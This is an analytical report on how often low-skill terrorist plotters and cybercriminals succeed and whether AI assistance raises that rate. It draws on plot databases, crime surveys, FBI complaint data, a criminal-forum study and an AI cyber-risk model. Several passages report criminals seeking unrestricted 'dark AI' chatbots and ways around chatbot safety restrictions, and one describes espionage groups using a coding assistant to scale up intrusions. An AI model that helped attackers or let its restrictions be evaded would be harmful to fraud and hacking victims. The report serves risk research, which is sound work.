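Property crimes raise the overall rates. Without the 243 of them, plotters used a weapon in about 35% of the remaining 958 plots, compared with 42.8% of all plots, and reached their goal in about 20%, compared with just over 30%. The lower figures are the right ones for judging how often people who set out to kill or injure others succeed. There is still a case for including property crimes, since arson and sabotage take planning and can do great damage.

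### Detection, error and poor secrecy

In all these collections, outside intervention ended more plots than the plotters' own mistakes did. PIRUS-Plots has about six foiled plots for every failed one. In Dahl's list, outsiders stopped 128 plots, while 24 failed in the attempt or were called off by the plotters. The EU's three-year total is 52 foiled and 17 failed, and 13 of the failures were left-wing or anarchist attacks.

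Police often arrest plotters before they have tried to build or use anything, so an arrest can hide incompetence that would have made the plot fail anyway. Dahl's figures may reflect this. Outsiders stopped 89 American domestic plots, and only six failed or were called off by the plotters. Overseas, outsiders stopped 39 plots, and 18 failed or were called off. American police may have caught domestic plotters earlier, leaving fewer to fail by themselves. The overseas attackers also chose harder targets, such as embassies and warships, which could also explain the difference.

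Among mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots that police did not stop, 23% failed because of error or a faulty weapon, about twice the rate for other types of plot. Only a quarter of the people behind these unstopped plots killed or injured four or more people. Luck and victims' escapes explain some of that shortfall, but it suggests that many of the arrested plotters would have achieved much less than they intended.

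Getting caught is often a failure of skill, like building a bomb that doesn't explode. Some plotters announce their plans, recruit carelessly or hand a training video to a shop assistant. Five of Dahl's domestic plots came to light because the plotters publicly threatened or announced them. In 1999 a Florida man, James Kenneth Gluck, wrote to judges in Colorado threatening biological warfare, and police searched his home. In PIRUS-Plots, somebody expressed or implied a threat beforehand in 47.8% of cases. Police first learned of about half of the foiled mass-casualty plots from social media posts or from tips by the community, family and friends.

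Still, not every disclosure is a mistake. A plotter who needs accomplices or a weapon has to talk to someone, and one who wants recognition may care more about being heard than about staying hidden. The data therefore can't separate poor secrecy from a lack of resources or a wish for attention. Why some low-skill plotters get caught and others don't is a separate question, but the counts do limit how much technical help alone could change.

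If every plotter in PIRUS-Plots who failed through error had managed to use a weapon, perhaps with advice from a chatbot, the weapon-use rate would have risen from 42.8% to 51%. If instead half of the foiled plots had escaped notice and then led to weapon use as often as the plots that nobody stopped, the rate would have risen to about 63%. The second figure is probably too high, since the people who got caught were likely less able than the rest, and the calculation takes the number of plots as fixed.

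## Why do low-skill plotters fail?

Terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed, according to *What Went Wrong* (2025), a comparison of completed and unsuccessful far-right plots in the United States. Counts of foiled and failed plots show who ended them, but not why other plots went ahead. Explaining that requires comparing plotters who used a weapon with plotters who didn't. Jensen and colleagues did this in a separate analysis of the violent plots in PIRUS-Plots, in which plotters used a weapon in 30% of the records.

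The figures in the table again come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a plot changes the odds of success when the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance is odds of 0.43. A figure above 1 means the feature raises the plotter's odds, and a figure below 1 means it lowers them. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

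| Feature | Odds of using a weapon | Odds of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plotter acquired a weapon | × 9.93 | × 3.49 |
| Soft target | × 3.00 | × 5.17 |
| Each extra tie to another extremist | × 1.26 | × 0.99* |
| Mass-casualty plot | × 0.31 | × 0.09 |
| Plotter expressed a threat | × 0.21 | × 0.42* |
| Plotter tried to recruit others | × 0.18 | × 0.49* |
| Bombing or assassination | × 0.18 | × 0.20 |
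| Police received a bystander's tip | × 0.08 | × 0.08 |
| Informant knew of the plot | × 0.07 | × 0.02 |
| Plotter acted alone | × 2.14* | × 0.71* |
| Plotter trained for the plot | × 0.81* | × 0.65* |

Acquiring a weapon, for example, would raise a plotter's chance of using one from 5% to 34%, or from 30% to 81%. An informant would cut a 30% chance to about 3%.

Hard targets, such as military bases and government buildings, cut the odds of using a weapon by two thirds and the odds of reaching the goal by about 80%. According to the study's summary, hard targets made success 82% less likely, but in the regression that figure is for bombings and assassinations. About three in four plots against military, government and infrastructure targets failed, while success rates against soft targets ranged from 46% to 72%.

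Some of these associations probably reflect reverse causation. Police who arrest a plotter early stop them from getting a weapon, and an informant is often there because police were already suspicious. The estimates are a good guide to which plots end in weapon use, but not to what would happen if only one feature changed.

### Knowledge and practical skill

Plotters who trained were no more likely to use a weapon than those who didn't. But the margin of error is wide, from a third to twice the odds of untrained plotters, so training could still have helped. The regression also codes training as yes or no for every record, so it probably counts unreported training as no training, which would hide some of the difference.

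Differences in outcome between types of attack are better evidence that skill matters. Bombings did much worse than simpler attacks in the regression, and START's study of 121 jihadist plots shows the same pattern. Almost half of those plots involved explosives and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults were more common among the successful ones. But a bombing usually requires more preparation time as well as more skill, and the extra time gives police and neighbours more chances to notice.

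Michael Kenney, who spent five months interviewing militants and counterterrorism officials in Britain and Spain, tried to explain in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) why written instructions did so little for amateurs. He distinguished techne, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual or website can pass on, from mētis, the practical knowledge that people get only by doing something repeatedly. He argued that the internet spread plenty of techne but was of limited use for mētis, and that this may be why al-Qaeda made so little use of it for training.

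His examples are in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were far better educated than the petty criminals whose bombs killed 56 people in London two years earlier. Mētis also depends on place. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled to rent a flat in California, learn English and finish pilot training. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years.

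These are a few cases picked with hindsight, and they don't isolate the effect of instructions. Two of the 2005 London bombers had trained in Pakistan, so they had formal teaching as well as local knowledge. The argument also concerns bombings and other complicated operations. It applies much less to knife attacks on strangers, which require little of either kind of knowledge.

Kenney points out that militants have to practise to become competent, but practice exposes them to the police. Those who avoid practising make mistakes that the police can also notice.

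### Materials

Acquiring a weapon is the strongest positive predictor of success in the regression, partly because success is defined as using one. This doesn't show that weapons were hard to get, since in 86% of the records the plotter had acquired the weapon the plot needed. If the plotters in the other 14% had also acquired one and used it as often as the rest, the share of plotters who used a weapon would have risen from 30% to at most 35%.

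A lack of materials may stop many more people than the 14% suggests. Some of the 86% may have got their weapon from an undercover officer and been unable to find one alone, and people who looked for a weapon, couldn't find one and gave up will mostly be missing from the data.

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), a study of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, cites research showing that lone attackers are significantly more lethal in the United States, possibly because firearms are easier to get there. If so, access to materials affects how much harm attackers do, even among equally skilled attackers. Other differences between countries, such as the attackers' ideologies, could also contribute.

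### Secrecy

Estimates of how many lone actors leak range from under half to nearly all. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2016) put the share at 46%. Schuurman and colleagues found that 86% of their lone actors had told others about their extremist convictions, often months or years before the attack. Tampe and Bondü (2025), in *Killing All Infidels*, found that 96% of the 48 offenders in 27 Islamist attacks in Germany had leaked, though not all 48 were lone actors. A research review, *Leaking in terrorist attacks*, puts the share at up to 90%.

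Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions and sources. Tampe and Bondü used prosecution files, and counted behaviour and an interest in similar attacks as leaks, as well as statements. Schuurman and colleagues mostly chose cases with a lot of information about the preparations, where a leak is most likely to be on record. The figure also depends on whether a study counts telling people about a belief or about a plan. In a study of 119 lone actors by Gill and colleagues, other people knew of the extremist ideology in 79% of cases, while family or friends knew of the intention to engage in terrorism in 64%.

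Leakage is also common outside terrorism, though perhaps less so. According to *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, 79 of 170 American mass shooters between 1966 and 2019, or 46.5%, told someone that they intended harm. Of those 79, 35 specifically mentioned a mass shooting, and the others spoke of violence in general.

The best evidence that leakage stops attacks is a study of 31 American lone actors inspired by ISIS. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, found in court records that 26 had leaked. Only two of the 26 began an attack, compared with three of the five who hadn't leaked, but five people is a tiny comparison group. Everyone in the sample had been convicted, so the study leaves out attackers who died during their attacks. Including them would probably increase the number of leakers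 who succeeded.

Many of the leaks were also part of police operations. Of the 26 plotters who leaked, 22 had been in contact with undercover FBI agents or informants, while none of the five who didn't leak had. In 21 cases the plotter confided in someone he believed was an ISIS sympathiser, and in some of those cases that person was working for the FBI. Plotters may have told the agents things they would have told nobody else, or the agents may have approached people who were already talking publicly. The second happened in at least some cases. One man, for example, had posted his support for ISIS on Facebook before he met the informant.

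A leak is often not enough to prevent an attack. Nearly all the German attackers had leaked, over an average of a year. Tampe and Bondü compared them with 52 people who leaked but didn't attack, and found that the attackers' leaks became more closely related to the offence over time. But the leaks rarely included details of the plan, so a friend or colleague might have heard something alarming without knowing what to make of it.

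A leak stops a plot only if somebody recognises it and acts. In the PIRUS-Plots regression data, 63% of records include an expressed threat, but police received a tip from a bystander in only 20%. Some threats reached informants, and others went to people who shared the plotter's views. Rose and Morrison suggest that some witnesses assume someone else will make the report.

Preparations can also give a plotter away. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) analysed 504 American plots from 1980 to 2015 and counted preparatory acts, such as meetings to discuss the plot or purchases of weapons, for 342 of them. Plots with two or fewer known acts succeeded at least partly 68% of the time, compared with 23.5% for those with more than ten. The study concludes that sophisticated plans are more likely to attract police attention.

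The true effect is probably smaller, because the count relies heavily on what prosecutors put in indictments. Prosecutors have good reason to document every step of a conspiracy that police stopped before the attack. In a long sting, the suspect's meetings with the informant about the plot could count as preparatory acts. Police surveillance may therefore increase the number of known acts, as well as result from them.

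### Working alone or with others

Accomplices can share the work of an attack, but any of them might talk, and studies differ on which effect is stronger. In START's jihadist study, 63.2% of lone wolves had some success. That percentage matches 12 of 19 people, a sample so small that the uncertainty range is about 40% to 80%. If the count of 12 is right, 13 of the other 102 plots, or 13%, had some success.

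Other research also suggests that people who act alone succeed more often. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) found that loners, conventional weapons and fewer preparatory acts were associated with success on the American far right. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier research that found jihadist lone wolves more successful than groups. ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism and antisemitism, counted ten Islamist incidents in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Lone perpetrators were responsible for seven, including all four that killed people.

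In the 504-plot analysis, larger groups succeeded more often. Plots by one person had at least partial success 50.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for two or three participants and 73.2% for four or more. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2016) that larger groups would fail more often. They suspect that lone plotters draw more attention because they have to do all the preparation themselves, but they call this explanation "largely conjecture".

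Much of the disagreement is about who counts as alone. START's definition of a lone wolf excludes anyone who met a supposed fellow believer face to face, even if that person was an undercover officer posing as a jihadist. The definition therefore removes many of the people caught in police stings, which probably explains much of why so few single-perpetrator plots count as the work of lone wolves. People who planned an attack alone, told nobody and gave up would also be missing from the data. Both omissions raise the success rate.

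Rose and Morrison used a looser definition of lone actors, which included people in pairs and threes and people who had met undercover agents. Only five of their 31 lone actors, or 16%, began an attack. Lone actors look more dangerous under the stricter definition. Having no contact with an informant seems to matter more than having no accomplices in whether a plotter begins an attack.

The kind of attack explains some of the rest. Lone attackers tend to choose simpler methods, and simpler methods succeed more often. The groups in the 504-plot analysis were also unlike the jihadists in START's other study. Environmental extremists were responsible for 126 of the plots, and they mostly attacked property. One of their groups, "the family", had more than twenty members but used simple methods that needed little preparation. A large group burning empty buildings can easily succeed more often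 than one man trying to bomb a crowd.

PIRUS-Plots partly avoids this problem because its regression covers only violent plots and adjusts for the type of attack. Plotters who acted alone had roughly twice the odds of using a weapon, but the margin of error runs from a 20% reduction to almost a sixfold increase. Their estimated odds of reaching the goal were lower, but that estimate is just as uncertain, so these data don't settle whether working alone helps.

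Each extra tie raises the odds of using a weapon by 26%, which is consistent with the findings above because the ties measured were connections to other extremists, not accomplices in the plot. Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone actors kept up social ties that were crucial to their motivation and ability to attack, so someone can plot alone and still have help or encouragement. Recruiting for a specific attack, however, went with much lower odds of success. Some of the people approached were presumably informants, and others may have refused and reported the plotter.

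A lone attacker may be more likely than a group to reach the point of using a weapon, but still do less harm. Schuurman and colleagues cite an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack and about 1.60 per group attack.

### Nerve

The evidence is weakest on plotters who lose their nerve, because they often leave no trace. START's jihadist study found that 16 plots had gone wrong at least partly for internal reasons, but that category combines mistakes with changes of mind. Dahl's count of nine called-off plots is about the only direct one, and some of those plots may have ended for practical reasons.

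Schuurman and colleagues treat nerve as part of an attacker's capability, because a person has to overcome moral barriers to killing as well as find a weapon. They cite research suggesting that these barriers are harder to overcome alone than in a group, where others can reinforce the commitment. This is consistent with PIRUS-Plots, in which clique members were much more likely to get beyond threats. It may also help explain why lone actors who do attack succeed fairly often. If lone actors are more likely to give up early and unnoticed, those who remain in the data will be unusually determined.

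The other obstacles can also weaken a plotter's nerve. Schuurman and colleagues argue that few people stay motivated without some belief that they can carry out the attack. A plotter who can't find a weapon or understand a set of instructions may decide that the attack is hopeless. The case would then be recorded as a change of mind, or more likely not recorded at all, even though the plotter gave up for lack of materials or knowledge.

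### The internet as an earlier test

If amateurs failed mainly because they lacked information, the internet should have made them more successful. Many of them used it. *Terrorism and the internet* (Binder and Kenyon, 2022) reviews a study of 227 terrorist actors in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2013, which found that 54% used the internet to learn and 32% used it to prepare an attack. Some of these figures rose markedly towards the end of the period. A follow-up study found that lone actors were 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online, and that people planning to use homemade bombs were also more likely to learn online.

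American plotters didn't become more successful as internet use spread. The share of PIRUS-Plots cases in which plotters reached their goal fell from 48.4% in 1990–2000 to 25.4% in 2011–2021, mostly because of a shift toward mass-casualty plots. In Jensen and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for the type of violent plot, the odds of reaching the goal were still 78% lower after 2002. The odds of using a weapon also appear to have fallen, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

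The later period also brought many more counterterrorism investigators, so comparing the two periods is a poor test of the internet's effect. Online instructions may have helped plotters while better policing hurt them more. If so, the success rate would have been even lower without the internet.

A narrower test is to look only at plots that the police didn't stop and ask how many failed through error or a faulty weapon. That share should have fallen if the internet had taught plotters to avoid mistakes. The PIRUS-Plots figures imply that it was about 9% in 1990–2000, 28% in 2001–2010 and 13% in 2011–2021, with no sign of steady improvement. But plotters attempted different crimes in each period, and the police may have caught the least competent ones first.

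People who learn online may be the ones with no better teacher. If they fail more often than people who trained with a group, that shows only that online material is a poor substitute for training, not that it is useless. Online activity can also help the police. In Rose and Morrison's study, 21 of the 26 leakers leaked online at some point, although they more often shared specific plans in conversation.

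Binder and Kenyon conclude that the threat from online radicalisation was "not overly high" and cite several studies in which people radicalised online posed the least threat. They limit that conclusion to the time of writing because terrorists' online activity was growing and accelerating.

The success rate also doesn't measure how many people try. START found that the number of jihadist plots, including successful ones, rose steeply after 2010 in the United States and in the allied countries it studied. ISIS turned to social media in 2014, in the middle of that rise. The internet may therefore have led more people to attempt attacks without making them much better at carrying them out. In that case, attacks could become more frequent even as a larger share of plots failed.

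## How often do low-skill cybercriminals succeed, and has AI changed that?

Terrorist plots are rare enough for researchers to list them and look up how each one ended. Cybercrime is far too common for that, and most of it leaves no trace. A fraudulent email that nobody opens produces no witness, court file or news report. Its sender can also try again a minute later, whereas a terrorist whose plot fails is usually under arrest. To measure how often cybercriminals succeed, researchers therefore have to decide whether an attempt means one message, one campaign or one person's whole criminal career.

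The failure rate depends on whether it is measured per email or per person. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 beginners each send 10,000 fraudulent emails, and one email in 20,000 persuades somebody to pay £200. Together they send ten million emails and find 500 victims, so 99.995% of the emails fail. If only luck separates the beginners, about 39% of them get at least one payment and the other 61% earn nothing. The average beginner makes £100.

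If a chatbot let each beginner send twice as many emails, without making them more convincing, there would be 1,000 victims, and about 63% of the beginners would now get a payment. But people who receive more fraudulent emails may become more suspicious. If that halved the success rate per email, the number of victims would fall back to 500.

### Surveys of victims

The best survey of organisations is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The polling firm Ipsos questioned businesses and charities for it between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had noticed a breach or attack, equivalent to about 612,000 businesses and 57,000 charities. Most of these had seen phishing (deceptive messages sent to get information, money or access), and half of the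 affected businesses had seen only phishing.

Many of the attacks that businesses notice fail, so DSIT separately estimates how many incidents count as crimes under the law and police recording rules. By that measure, 19% of businesses were victims of about 5.19 million crimes, all but 70,000 of them phishing. The median victim suffered three crimes and the mean was 19, so a minority of businesses that were hit repeatedly account for much of the total.

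DSIT's fraud estimate is closer to a count of attempts that earned money. Breaches and attacks led to about 130,000 frauds against businesses, or one for every 40 crimes. The success rate per message must be far lower than one in 40, because the survey can't include emails that a filter removed or that staff deleted without thinking about them. It also leaves out break-ins that nobody discovered.

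Most losses were small. The median cost was £0 for a business's most disruptive breach and £110 for a fraud. One in ten fraud victims estimated the cost at about £12,000 or more. DSIT warns that the most expensive incidents are too rare for a survey of this size to measure well.

Some interviewees thought phishing had become easier to carry out and more frequent, yet the share of businesses that noticed any phishing fell from 42% to 38% in two years. Both could be true, because each business counts once no matter how many phishing emails it receives. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, affected 1% of businesses, down from 3% in each of the two previous years.

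Individuals also tend to lose small sums. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used its Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. About 3 million of them cost the victim money, and 70% of those cost less than £250.

Hacking and computer viruses, which the crime survey groups as computer misuse, have become less common. The estimate fell from 1.8 million incidents in the year to March 2017 to 745,000 in the year to March 2023, then rose by 37%, as Turner reported in *ONS*, a news article about the survey. *Computer misuse incidents fall 21% in latest crime survey data* reports that it had dropped to about 686,000 by the year to September 2025. The figures show no lasting increase in the almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when anybody could ask a chatbot for help. But a household survey covers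 only what people notice, and it can't distinguish amateur attackers from professionals.

### Complaints to the FBI

Americans made 1,008,597 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losing $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The average of $20,699 per complaint is far above the typical British loss, probably in large part because people who lose a lot have more reason to complain. Failed attempts mostly go unreported.

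Much of the money also goes to well-organised criminals. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes most of it to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. An enterprise with that much money and labour is not a low-skill actor, even if its workers have no training.

In 2025 the FBI also began counting complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

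| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

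Investment fraud made up 71% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Malware, data breaches and ransomware together produced only 118 such complaints, but this count is a poor measure of how often intruders used AI, because the victim of a ransomware attack can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the program. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise AI was involved either. Other complaints may overstate its role, for example if the "AI" was only a feature of the fake investment on offer. About 40% of the complaints that mention AI don't appear under any crime type, and there are no figures from an earlier year to compare with.

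The ransomware figures are low for other reasons too. The reported losses of $32 million usually leave out lost business and repair costs, and some victims report no loss. The complaint center also doesn't count victims who report directly to an FBI field office.

### Prosecutions

Much of the research on terrorist plots relies on court records, but they are of little use for studying cybercrime. When a member of parliament asked how many cybercriminals the courts had convicted, the justice minister Jake Richards replied that no offence in English law is specifically defined as "cyber crime" and pointed instead to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main law against hacking (Richards, 2025, *Cybercrime*).

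Between April 2020 and March 2025, 992 offences under the Act reached a first court hearing, according to Crown Prosecution Service figures on Parallel Parliament, a website that carries parliamentary answers. The yearly number stayed between 179 and 232. The 197 offences in the last year equal about one for every 3,500 incidents in the latest crime survey estimate. Turner estimated that victims report about one in 14 incidents to the police or to Action Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting centre. If that still holds, victims report about 49,000 incidents a year, and the number of offences that reach court is 0.4% of that. The headline of an earlier article by Hellard, *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*, gives a similar rate.

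The few who reach court are usually convicted. In 2018, courts convicted 45 of 51 defendants under the Act, according to The Register (2019), and police cautioned another 51 people. From 2008 to 2018, 16% of those convicted went straight to prison.

These ratios somewhat overstate the criminals' safety. One defendant may have attacked thousands of people, prosecutors can use other laws, such as fraud laws, and many attackers are abroad, out of reach of the British police. Even so, police stopped about half of the American terrorist plots on record, while a hacker's chance of arrest over any single attempt is close to zero. A beginner can therefore fail for months without anyone intervening. The defendants who appear in court are an unusual group, so we can't assume that other attackers are equally skilled.

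### Beginners before AI

Researchers learn more about beginners from the online forums where cybercriminals trade tools and advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how the forums changed over four decades. In the 1980s a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. In the 1990s larger communities formed around these people, and newcomers, called "skids", started by running programs they didn't understand.

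From the 2000s, sellers found it more profitable to rent out a working service, with customer support, than to sell a tool that buyers struggled to use. One group might specialise in breaking into computers and selling the access, while another rented out a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Most cybercrime now relies on ready-made code, scripts and website templates. Customers who rent a service don't need to turn written instructions into practical skill, which amateur bombers had trouble doing.

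The business side remained difficult. Criminals had to find customers or victims, keep servers running, get the money out and stay ahead of the companies trying to block them. Earlier research by Collier, Thomas and others found that the people who did much of this work were often underpaid, bored and overworked. Criminal ventures also lack investors and legal protection from rivals, so most experiments fail before they grow.

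Nobody seems to have counted how many beginners give up. In 2023, one forum user bet that if 5,000 people copied a scheme to make money from an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. That is a 0.1% success rate, but the user was trying to talk others out of the idea. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only a fraction of people running romance scams and similar schemes earn a sustainable income, and that those who do work hard for it. As in the invented example, a trade can have many victims even if most people in it earn almost nothing.

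### What 97,895 forum threads show about AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that AI had changed this. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, then kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022.

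That number counts threads that matched search words such as "model" and "prompt", which turn up in all sorts of conversations, so it doesn't show how many criminals use AI. When the researchers had a language model sort the threads, it put 97.3% of them outside its categories for vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. The remaining 2,603 threads were mostly relevant, but the language model nearly always put them in the wrong category. It labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone past an obstacle, but the researchers rightly don't rely on that figure.

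The main findings come from two researchers who read and analysed 3,203 threads: 2,603 picked out by the language model, 300 chosen at random, and 300 chosen to cover the topics found by a statistical model. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were an important check because the language model's selection alone would have made vibe coding look far more common than it was.

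Forum users took up AI mainly for schemes that already relied on volume and earned very little per attempt. They filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, produced e-books, ran social media accounts and wrote to romance scam targets. Some schemes typically earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed hours of editing and supervision. Some users sold fake nude images of real women, which Hughes and colleagues consider a more urgent problem than AI's effect on hacking.

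People used AI much less for breaking into computers. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in. Many users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safety restrictions, but most of them wanted free access or to speculate about the future, and hardly anyone described a practical success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it did nothing ordinary ChatGPT couldn't do with its restrictions removed.

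People who could already program saved time, much as they would in a legitimate job. Beginners gained little, partly because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. When AI-written code broke, they couldn't tell which part was wrong or explain the problem well enough for the chatbot to fix it. Many also came to the forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't offer. Safety restrictions on mainstream chatbots also helped limit misuse. After late 2024, users complained that ways around the restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within days.

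AI made some kinds of crime less profitable. Website owners blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and some romance scammers said that lonely people had turned to chatbots instead. Others thought victims had become more suspicious from seeing so much generated content. Changes like these would explain the fall in the success rate in the invented example.

The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it misses private groups, professional gangs and criminals who have moved to messaging apps. Successful users also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were working well, somebody would be selling tools or lessons based on it, as happened with earlier techniques. That argument is reasonable for skilled criminals, who have something to sell, but weaker for beginners. Beginners who get all the help they need from a chatbot have no reason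 to ask on a forum, so this method may find fewer of them as AI gets better at helping them.

The findings also depend on how two people read the posts. The researchers began with a sceptical view of AI and call scenarios in which it escapes human control "effectively science fiction". But a much smaller study they cite, of 160 threads, also found little successful use of dark AI. By contrast, another study found that reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams increased after ChatGPT's release, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

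### What companies have disclosed

AI companies and security firms give a more worrying account, and they can see evidence that forum researchers can't, such as a user's conversations with a chatbot or the traces an intruder leaves on a network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an Anthropic report as part of its evidence that AI gave attackers meaningful help in 2025. It also cites OpenAI when describing risks that range from low-skilled individuals writing more convincing phishing emails to governments developing advanced malware.

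These accounts give little information on the most important question about low-skill attackers, whether people without training have broken into systems they couldn't have entered before. Hughes and colleagues reviewed such reports and found that cases of AI-assisted hacking nearly always involved governments or groups linked to them. In one case, Anthropic said that espionage groups had used its coding assistant to run freely available hacking tools on a larger scale. A published rebuttal argued that these attempts often failed. Espionage groups have money and trained staff, so even their successes would be weak evidence of what a teenager working alone could do.

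A company also chooses which cases to publish. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and dramatic cases attract more attention than the many failed attempts. The companies rarely release the data, so outsiders can't work out how many attempts lie behind each success. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company may prefer not to advertise how its product helped a criminal, and it can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. A single well-documented intrusion by a beginner would prove that AI can make the difference, but it wouldn't show how often that happens.

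### Splitting the risk into four factors

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the effect. Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, and the team built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The beginners in the invented example do 1,000 × 10,000 × 1/20,000 × £200, or £100,000, of damage. Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each of the four by 50%, the damage would be about five times as high.

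Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker must complete every step. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five steps succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 90%, the attacker would succeed 59% of the time.

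The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to governments that steal secrets. The researchers used incident data and an expert's review to estimate the damage from each without AI. They then estimated it with the best AI available in October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest problems in their tests. They measured AI ability on two sets of 40 problems, Cybench, which contains hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws.

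With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable governments. One explanation is that AI tools might get in the way of experts, but part of the fall seems to come from how the damage was estimated. The estimates with AI covered a narrower range than those without it and left out some of the most extreme possibilities, which lowered the average.

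No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and a factor that mattered greatly in one often mattered little in another. Attempts per attacker never contributed the most, on the reasoning that police attention and a lack of servers would limit how much each criminal could do, but the number of attackers could still rise. In a scenario where fairly unskilled criminals buy stolen passwords and extort money, AI didn't improve the chance of success, but the total number of attacks rose more than in almost any other scenario. More criminals also attacked small companies with ransomware, while the number attacking large ones changed little. The internet may have had a similar effect on jihadist plots, with more people trying but not getting much better at it.

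All of these results depend heavily on judgement. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effects, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons and ranges. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could solve easy problems or very hard ones.

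For the other scenarios, the researchers asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human reviewed its answers. In the scenario that both the human and simulated experts covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage. If the humans were right, the figures for the other eight scenarios may be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the nine human experts could all be wrong too, and they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

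Another weakness of the amateur phishing result is that neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers had to assume that skill at hacking puzzles is some guide to skill at writing fraudulent emails. It may be, since both have improved as models have become more capable, but the tests don't show how closely the two are related.

The models and the forum study conflict less than they seem to. Murray and colleagues estimate how much damage could follow if every attacker in a scenario used AI fully and without restrictions. Hughes and colleagues looked at what forum users had done, and found that many hadn't adopted AI for hacking, had given up on it or had run into its restrictions. AI's actual effect can stay small for a time even if its potential effect is large. The gap would close if restrictions became easier to avoid, or if the tools became good enough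 that beginners no longer needed to understand them.

### Newer agents

The second possibility has become more likely. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench problems, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. AI systems released in 2026 are even more capable, so the hypothetical AI in Murray and colleagues' models is probably closer to today's AI than the one they called state of the art. The estimated damage was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. The simulated experts often reasoned that AI would make much more difference once it overcame a few narrow obstacles, such as difficulty exploiting real software flaws.

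For beginners, a more important change may be that AI agents can now do more of the checking. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The forum users who warned that novices wouldn't know which part of the code had broken were mostly describing chatbots that left all the checking to the user. Hughes and colleagues also cite research from early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but that result is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

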